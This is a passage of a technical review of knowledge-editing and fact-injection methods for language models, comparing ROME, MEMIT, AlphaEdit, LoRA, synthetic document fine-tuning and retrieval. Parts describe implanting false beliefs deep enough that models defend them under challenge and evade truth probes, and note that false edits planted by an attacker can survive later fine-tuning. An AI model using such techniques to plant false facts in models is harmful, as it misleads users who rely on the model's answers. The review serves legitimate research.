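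After ROME edits, GPT-J got 53.8% of the logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because a popular subject has more related facts that need to change.

In most failures, the edit had disturbed the related facts without updating them. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA, the model gave the original answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in the rest.

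Placing the fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. Ren and colleagues later found that retrieval had a similar lead in portability.

*MQuAKE* (2023), a benchmark of multi-step questions, tested fine-tuning, which Cohen and colleagues did not. It used GPT-J and facts that had changed in the real world. Its fine-tuning baseline predates the corrections to the loss and the training order. Every method except fine-tuning inserted the facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell well below the unedited model's. Accuracy fell further as more facts were inserted together. It rose substantially with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its intermediate steps, so the edited models could evidently use a new fact much better once they had written it down.

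The direct scores are very low. In *K-Edit* (2025), GPT-J correctly answered 9.2% of MQuAKE's multi-step questions after MEND edits, and the reported relative gains imply about 8% for both ROME and MEMIT. K-Edit, a method designed for such questions, reached 14.5%. The unedited model scored 43.4% with the original facts, so it failed more than half of the questions even without an edit.

### Memorised facts in two-step questions

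Older models and weak baselines don't fully explain these results. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) found the same failure after ordinary LoRA training of six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The facts came from a biomedical and an academic database, and before this training the models could answer at most 6% of the questions about them.

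A chained question requires two facts, which the model trains on separately. In one example, the training questions are which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3) and which drug targets IGFBP3 (mecasermin). The test question is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo. No chained question appears in training.

After 50 passes over 1,000 facts, the models recalled 97.4% to 99.8% of them but answered only 4.6% to 18.2% of the chained questions. Both scores required an exact match, so stricter scoring of the chained answers can't explain the gap. More data didn't help, and accuracy on chained questions stayed between 8% and 18% with anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts.

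The models did much better on a different kind of two-step question, scoring 77% to 98% when asked which protein carries both of two given drugs. But they had also been trained to give that protein as an answer to a question about either drug alone, so a model can often succeed by repeating what it memorised.

Dai and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. In each run, they trained a fresh copy of the model for 30 passes on only the facts behind one question.

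| Model | Passes to memorise, LoRA | Passes to memorise, full | Chained accuracy, LoRA (%) | Chained accuracy, full (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.9 | 2.1 | 33 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.9 | 2.5 | 32 | 61 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.8 | 2.6 | 32 | 30 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.4 | 2.4 | 30 | 32 |

Full fine-tuning memorised the facts four to five times as fast as LoRA. The two Qwen models also used the facts better after full fine-tuning, but the LLaMA models did not. Both methods used the same learning rate, which puts LoRA at a disadvantage, so its slower memorisation may be due to the settings.

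The accuracy in these small runs probably overstates how well the models reason. A model that has just learned two answers, IGFBP3 and mecasermin, can get the chained question right half the time by picking one at random. The scoring here was also more lenient, because it accepted any output that contained the answer.

### Moving a hidden state to another layer

One explanation is that the fact is stored in the wrong layers for a two-step question. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) studied two-step questions about facts that models had learned in their original training. The model first works out the intermediate answer, such as the country that Sydney is in, and by then the computation may have passed the layers that hold the fact needed for the second step. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back to some earlier layer corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The difficulty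 is therefore partly a general weakness of transformers and not specific to edits.

This would be a particular problem for ROME when the new fact belongs to the second step, because the question doesn't name the edited subject and so the usual key never occurs at the edited layer. But in Cohen and colleagues' averages, ROME scored about 38% whether the extra step came before or after the edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two cases more carefully, testing GPT-J on 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second. It scores the edited step, the unedited step and the whole question separately, and compares edits at different layers, including repeated edits of the same fact.

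Dai and colleagues adapted the copying technique to facts inserted by fine-tuning and called their version self-patching. They ran a chained question through the model and saved the hidden state at the first subject ("embryo") after one layer. They reran the question, replaced the state at another layer with the saved one, and let the computation continue. They repeated this for every pair of layers. The procedure adds no information, so a right answer suggests that the model already contained the information needed to produce it.

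For the biomedical facts in Qwen2.5, accuracy on chained questions (in %) was:

| Model | Plain question | With chain of thought | State from an unrelated question | Own state moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| 3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| 7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

The last column is an upper bound, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers gave the right answer. The 7-billion-parameter model has 28 layers, so there were 784 pairs to try per question. The control with an unrelated state replaced the state at one layer at a time, so it had only 28 attempts. This difference could explain part of the gap between those columns. Chain-of-thought prompting still tripled the largest model's accuracy with a single attempt.

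Other results make pure luck unlikely. The most useful moves took states from early or late layers and put them in the middle of the network. On Qwen2.5-3B, states from the original training question worked at much the same pairs of layers as states from the chained question (a correlation of 0.80). In the single-question runs where the model eventually learned to answer the chained question, at least one move already gave the answer fully at the moment of memorisation in 63% to 73% of cases. Without a move, the model could answer at that point in only 5% to 12% of cases.

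Dai and colleagues then turned the idea into a change in training. Let $h_{\text{mid}}$ be the subject's hidden state halfway through the network and $h_{\text{late}}$ its state three quarters of the way through. The new loss is

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

The second term pulls the middle state towards the late one, which training treats as fixed. It keeps changing the model after the loss on the answers has become too small to do so. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% on the 3-billion-parameter version. It rose by only about two points on the two small LLaMA models. Memorisation stayed at around 98%.

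In a pilot test on Qwen2.5-3B, pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. This complicates the explanation, because the direction should matter if the problem were simply that the middle layers lacked a fact the late layers held. The gain does depend on token position, since the same loss on the tokens just before the subject had no effect. After the best version of this training, the model still failed more than 80% of the chained questions.

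Another approach is to train directly on multi-step questions. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, used Wikidata questions of up to four steps to train a hypernetwork, a second network that generates a LoRA adapter for the main model. As the main model grew, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA improved slightly faster on familiar subject areas, while the hypernetwork improved much faster on unfamiliar ones. This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the test. According to one passage, the facts are not available at test time, but according to another, the hypernetwork generates its adapter from them at test time. If the hypernetwork receives the relevant fact, it has an advantage over the fine-tuned models on facts that none of them saw in training.

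### Training on documents that take the fact to be true

All these tests used one or a few short sentences per fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, inserted facts with far more text and tested their use more broadly. They measured "belief depth", meaning how far an inserted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. They wrote 24 false facts in four grades of plausibility:

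| Grade | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

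Slocum and colleagues inserted one fact at a time into the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using three methods, two of which were prompting and AlphaEdit. Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best. For AlphaEdit, they turned each clause of the description into a single-sentence edit, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

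The third way was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model came up with types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type, then wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens for one fact. Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on both sets.

The first group of tests checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks. For the cake fact, it had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for equipment maintenance, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judged whether each response matched the false temperature or the true one. Prompting and document training both succeeded on most facts, though not on egregious ones in the practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed,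 often inserting one aspect of a fact without changing the rest to match.

Scores on events after the cutoff are weak evidence about any method. The unedited model already tended to favor the false versions, because Slocum and colleagues had chosen surprising real events and the false version of each was that it hadn't happened.

The second group of tests challenged the model. In one, researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, they asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the fact. In a third, another model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompting failed in these tests, but the models trained on documents mostly kept to the inserted fact, and in debates they often argued back with supporting details from the invented world. A model instructed to pretend that the fact was true did well on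 direct questions but not when told to scrutinise its answers, so the document-trained models were probably doing more than pretending.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues repeated the insertion with six facts in Qwen3-32B and had the model reason for up to 1,200 tokens. In one transcript, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose the inserted 450°F. By contrast, when Ren and colleagues tested AlphaEdit edits in a reasoning model, the written reasoning often led away from the inserted answer.

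Document training was much less reliable on egregious facts. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text stating the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A fact's probability under the untrained model predicted success fairly well, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. Ge and colleagues had found a similar dependence for LoRA when they inserted absurd categories.

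### Probes of the hidden states

The third group of tests examined the model's internal states. Slocum and colleagues used 200 ordinary questions to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a hidden state, to separate true statements from false ones. They then applied it to the inserted facts. After either prompting or document training, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false, except for the egregious facts. But facts inserted by prompting passed this test even though the model abandoned them when challenged, so a pass doesn't show that a fact will last.

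A stricter version trained the probe to catch the inserted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and included 20 others that they had not inserted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic. The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all the document-trained events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. Detection doesn't necessarily mean the model treats a fact as false. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have picked up on such differences.

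Document training also made models bring up the inserted fact where it didn't belong. After training on a false account of the ALS drug Relyvrio's approval, a model mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. Adding web text to the training data reduced this. So did starting each synthetic document with a short tag that the model saw but was not trained to predict. This taught the model to raise the subject mainly after the tag. Even so, the final models mentioned the inserted facts somewhat more often than the original model did.

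### Method and data

AlphaEdit and document training differ in both method and data. AlphaEdit received single-sentence claims, while LoRA received 20 million tokens of varied text, so much of document training's advantage could come from the data.

Slocum and colleagues tested the data's effect by keeping 40,000 texts and varying how many different prompts had generated them. At the lowest setting, all the texts were paraphrases of the description. This made little difference to direct questions. On the related tasks and indirect consequences, models trained on more varied documents did much better. LoRA alone therefore doesn't produce a fact that the model reasons with. (The paraphrases that Gangadhar and Stratos used vary even less.)

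Other features of the documents mattered in different degrees:

- Stating the fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another helped a great deal. Realism and the credibility of the people quoted hardly mattered.
- The effect usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and egregious facts needed more.
- For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set worked about as well as using new documents throughout. For one egregious fact, cutting the set from 40,000 to 2,000 at the same number of training steps lowered success on open questions from 80% to 50%.

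Adapter rank limited performance less. A rank-1 adapter did badly after one pass over the documents but well after ten, which is consistent with the capacity measurements.

Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many rewrites of each claim and found no consistent improvement. But each rewrite was still a single sentence, and many of them probably had similar keys and so interfered with one another. Adding more sentences about a claim is therefore not equivalent to adding documents about it.

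Tests that insert running text give every method the same material. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* used questions whose target answer is a whole passage. The measure is ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap of words in order. For locality, it compares the edited model's output with the original model's. The scores for single edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one of its two datasets were:

| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Locality |
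| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 23.7 | 23.5 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 42.4 | 47.9 |
| MEMIT | 29.8 | 28.5 | 60.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 26.8 | 25.9 | 63.1 |
| UnKE | 93.3 | 79.3 | 53.9 |
| AnyEdit | 99.5 | 77.6 | 60.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 93.9 | 71.9 | 56.3 |
| Localised fine-tuning | 100.0 | 97.1 | 50.0 |

AlphaEdit barely improved on the unedited model. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit store a single value, which suits a name better than a passage. UnKE and AnyEdit, later locate-then-edit methods for long text that update a whole transformer layer, reproduced the passages well. The failure with long text is therefore limited to the usual versions of locate-then-edit.

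Fine-tuning had earlier done badly on this task because of poor settings. On the second dataset, training one down-projection matrix on only the last token gave an overall ROUGE-L of 21.6, while training it on the whole passage gave 71.3. Training that matrix in every layer lowered the score to 17.9. Using the model's normal chat format helped in every setting. Localised fine-tuning's lead on reworded questions also holds against AnyEdit's originally published results, which were better than those in this comparison.

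AdaLoRA was competitive when trained on one passage at a time, but its overall score on the second dataset fell from 70.6 to 45.2 with batches of ten and to 22.1 with batches of a hundred. Localised fine-tuning declined more slowly. Repeated passes had restored AdaLoRA's performance on short facts, so the drop may be due more to the training procedure than to a limit of LoRA.

These scores measure how closely the model reproduces a passage, and none of the questions cover what follows from it. Dai and colleagues found almost perfect memorisation but 5% to 18% accuracy on chained questions, so a score near 100 is not evidence that the model can reason with the passage.

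A fair test would combine the two kinds of experiment. One set of runs would give LoRA, localised fine-tuning and a long-text method such as AnyEdit the same documents, the same web text for protection and a similar amount of computation. A second set would give LoRA and AlphaEdit only the single-sentence claims. Every model would then be tested on the bakery questions, the challenges and general capability. If LoRA trained on the short claims also failed the bakery questions, the success of synthetic document fine-tuning would be due mostly to the documents.

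## Later training, cost and the retrieval alternative

Developers often fine-tune a model again after inserting facts, to adapt it to a task or customer. This changes weights that the inserted facts depend on, so it could erase them, just as training on facts one after another overwrites the earlier ones.

### Edits followed by fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, inserted between 100 and 10,000 facts with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then trained the edited models on common-sense questions unrelated to those facts. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and the direction of the weights separately. With 1,000 ZsRE facts, reliability (in %) was:

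| Model | Editing method | Before later training | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

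Over all the ZsRE runs on these models, full fine-tuning lowered reliability by 38% on average, and LoRA and DoRA by about 30% each. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but lowered Llama 2's score by at least 70% in every run. MEMIT's score on GPT-2 XL rose as some edits that had failed began to work, possibly because the training weakened other edits that had interfered with them.

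Larger sets of edits were usually more fragile. On GPT-J, MEMIT kept 90% of its score after LoRA training when it had edited 100 facts, and 69% when it had edited 10,000. Training on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions that draw on many facts, usually did more damage than training on the common-sense questions.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models keep their edits better, but the evidence is weak. Llama 2 is slightly larger than GPT-J but lost more than twice as much on average. Their only reported result for Llama 3.1 on ZsRE uses MEND, whose reliability with 1,000 facts fell from 82.2% to 63.4% after DoRA fine-tuning. They also tried a DeepSeek model but left it out of the fine-tuning tests because the edits worked so poorly.

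They also report that AlphaEdit's edits are easier to erase than MEMIT's. This is clearest on Llama 2, where LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's score by 43 points and MEMIT's by 5. But MEMIT had inserted far less to begin with, and its score after LoRA was still lower than AlphaEdit's. On GPT-2 XL, LoRA removed a slightly larger share of MEMIT's score than of AlphaEdit's.

Their explanation is that AlphaEdit writes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising its loss. The gradient formula suggests the opposite, because a plain gradient step changes a matrix only along the keys in the training data and leaves unused directions alone. However, Adam and LoRA's random starting matrix both weaken this protection, and training in lower layers can change the edited key itself.

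The ZsRE scores probably overstate how many edits survive. A score of 88.79% after 100 edits is impossible if each edit is marked right or wrong, so the measure must give partial credit. An unedited Llama 2 scored 37% on ZsRE in Huang and colleagues' tests, so AlphaEdit's 50.5% after LoRA may not be far above what Llama 2 would score without edits. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's score fell from 99.1% to 52.4%, close to what choosing randomly between the old and new objects would score.

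Fine-tuning that erases an edit doesn't always restore the old answer. One edit made the model give Philadelphia instead of Paris as the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars, and after fine-tuning, the model answered "London".

### Freezing the edited layers

Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 2 survived later training less well when the edited layers were frozen than when all layers were trained. With 1,000 CounterFact facts, reliability was 90.6% after training all layers, 60.3% after training only the unedited layers and 57.8% after training only the edited ones. This is hard to explain if later training erases edits only by changing the edited layers.

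However, in the paper's main results, 90.6% is GPT-2 XL's score after DoRA, while Llama 2's is 56.9%. The all-layer figure for 100 facts also matches GPT-2 XL's score. If the comparison mixed up the two models, freezing the edited layers did no harm and may have helped slightly.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that freezing layers during later training helped models keep edited facts. They inserted 50 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL, one per copy of the model, and then trained only five neighbouring layers at a time. The models lost the most edits when those five layers were centred on the edited layer. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, the models kept the edits as well as they kept facts from their original training.

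Wen and Zhang also tested facts inserted by fine-tuning a single layer, and compared them with edits by ROME, MEMIT and MALMEN, a method similar to MEND. They then trained the edited models on web text, true CounterFact statements, film reviews or instructions. The models generally lost more of the edits than of their original knowledge. Edits by ROME and MEMIT faded most, except after training on the CounterFact statements, when ROME's lasted best. So facts inserted by fine-tuning can fade too, but apparently no faster than ROME's in most cases. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from only fifty facts, mostly in one old model. Neither paper tested facts inserted with LoRA, with repeated passes over thousands of facts or with synthetic documents.

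Cheng and colleagues point out that edit decay matters for both useful and harmful edits. A developer may have to reinsert a useful edit in every model fine-tuned from the edited one. An unwanted edit, such as false information planted by an attacker, may survive in those models, so fine-tuning isn't a dependable way to remove such edits from a model of unknown origin. Editing can also make later training less effective. Scores on the new task were 6% lower on average with LoRA and 15% lower with full fine-tuning, mostly because of Llama 2. When either order is possible, it seems safer to train for the task first and insert the facts afterwards.

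### Time, memory and preparation

Yang and colleagues measured the average time per edit when inserting 3,000 ZsRE facts into LLaMA-3-8B:

| Method | Seconds per fact | Time for 3,000 facts | Preparation for each model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMIT | 9.90 | 8.3 hours | Key statistics for each edited layer |
| AlphaEdit | 12.31 | 10.3 hours | Key statistics and a projection matrix for each edited layer |
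| Localised fine-tuning (LocFT-BF) | 0.27 | 14 minutes | Choice of layer and matrix |

The slowness of MEMIT and AlphaEdit has been attributed to additional matrix calculations. Their separate gradient search for each fact must also take much of the time, whereas fine-tuning handles many facts in each step.

The key statistics are the matrix $C$ in the formulas for ROME and MEMIT. A key in LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so $C$ has about 206 million entries for each edited layer and takes up 0.8 GB in 32-bit numbers. AlphaEdit's projection matrix is the same size. One set of matrices per model is enough for any number of edits. Slocum and colleagues ran AlphaEdit on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, where each matrix would take about 3.3 GB, so Yang and colleagues' claim that such matrices make these methods practically infeasible for larger models is too strong.

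Localised fine-tuning can also require long preparation. Yang and colleagues chose where in the model to fine-tune after 160 training runs of 1,000 facts each. At 0.27 seconds per fact, those runs would take about 12 hours, not counting the tests of general capability. A developer who uses a published location can skip them.

Full fine-tuning needs by far the most memory. In a common set-up with Adam, each trained weight takes about 16 bytes for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 128 GB, plus space for intermediate results. Training one down-projection matrix, or a rank-16 adapter on all the matrices, adds less than 1 GB to the 16 GB that the frozen weights occupy.

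Synthetic document fine-tuning requires generating a large amount of text before training. Slocum and colleagues generated 20 million tokens for one fact, about three times the length of all the questions and answers in WikiBigEdit. Even 2,000 documents, the low end of what usually worked, come to a million tokens. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used a lighter method to train on whole documents. A 120-billion-parameter model wrote 20 questions about each chunk of text, and the smaller model they were adapting answered them.

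### Removing a fact

A LoRA adapter is the easiest weight change to remove, because a developer can switch it off, or subtract it from the model's weights if it has been merged into them. Subtraction also undoes a ROME or MEMIT edit if the developer saved the weight change. For a ROME edit to LLaMA-3-8B, this means saving two vectors with 18,432 numbers in total.

Undoing fine-tuning requires a copy of the original values of any weights the training changed. At 16-bit precision, the copy takes up about 16 GB for a whole 8-billion-parameter model but only 117 MB for one down-projection matrix.

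Removing one fact while keeping the rest is harder. When a model learns many facts together, by full fine-tuning or in one adapter, the weight change can't be separated into a part for each fact, so the developer has to go back to the original weights and train on the remaining facts. With batch MEMIT, a program that keeps the method's two running totals could instead subtract the unwanted fact's terms and recompute the change. For a single layer, this would give the same model as a batch that never included the fact.

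With facts inserted in sequence, a developer can subtract one saved change, but the later edits were computed with that change in place. Suppose the first edit adds $\Delta_1$ and a later one adds $\Delta_2$, chosen so that the key $k_2$ produces the value $v_2$:

$$(W+\Delta_1+\Delta_2)\,k_2 = v_2$$

Subtracting $\Delta_1$ leaves the output $v_2-\Delta_1k_2$. The later fact should remain intact if the two keys barely overlap, but it may be lost if both facts are about the same person. Restoring the original weights and reinserting the remaining facts avoids this problem.

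Subtracting the edit is also unreliable after later fine-tuning, because that training adjusted other weights while the edit was in place. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is a poor way to remove an edit, since it may leave the edit intact or, as with Laurent Cars, produce an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one.

### What retrieval costs

With retrieval, adding, correcting or deleting a fact only means changing an entry in a store. The cost comes when the model answers. Ren and colleagues compared their retrieval baseline, SCR, with AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 facts and answers of 50 tokens:

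| Method | Seconds to add a fact | Seconds to answer a question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCR | 0.00 | 1.75 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.07 | 0.83 |

SCR was also more accurate, as in the paper's other sequential tests. However, it delays every question, including those unrelated to the new facts. On time alone, AlphaEdit therefore makes up for its slow editing after about 15 questions per inserted fact. Localised fine-tuning, at 0.27 seconds per fact, would need less than one question, though that timing comes from a different experiment.

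The delay hardly grew with the size of the store. Answers took 1.67 seconds with 100 facts and 1.75 seconds with 1,000, and GPU memory use stayed at about 31 GB. Reading a few short facts can't explain most of the delay, since Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B reads 120,000 tokens in 0.4 to 0.8 seconds on H200 GPUs. SCR's search and filtering steps are a more likely cause, so a simpler retrieval system could be faster.

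Long documents make a stronger case for changing the weights. The patient records in the tests by Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues average nearly 12,000 tokens, and without caching the model has to process the record again for every question. A model with a LoRA adapter processes only the question. But it is less accurate, averaging 64.5 over the five sets of questions, compared with 73.6 when the right document is in the prompt.

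Adapters do much worse when the system has to find the document itself. On questions about technical notes, LoRA scored 57.4 when it used the adapter for the top search result and 23.5 when it averaged the adapters for the top three. A single adapter trained on all the notes scored 40.0.

Changing the weights is still worthwhile for facts that rarely change and that many questions depend on, especially if the model must answer quickly or run on a device without a searchable store. It also suits facts that should influence answers even when a search based on the question wouldn't find them. A model trained on synthetic documents is also more likely to keep a fact when challenged than one given the fact in a prompt.

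There is little published evidence from deployed systems. Cheng and colleagues describe LoRA adapters as standard in industry and name Azure, Google Cloud and Hugging Face among the services that distribute or support them, but those adapters fit a model to a task or a client rather than maintain a list of individual facts. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues, who work at Amazon, write that methods for putting documents into a model are widely used, but their results come from benchmarks. The results for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also come from research experiments, so they don't show how an edited model performs over months of use and updates.
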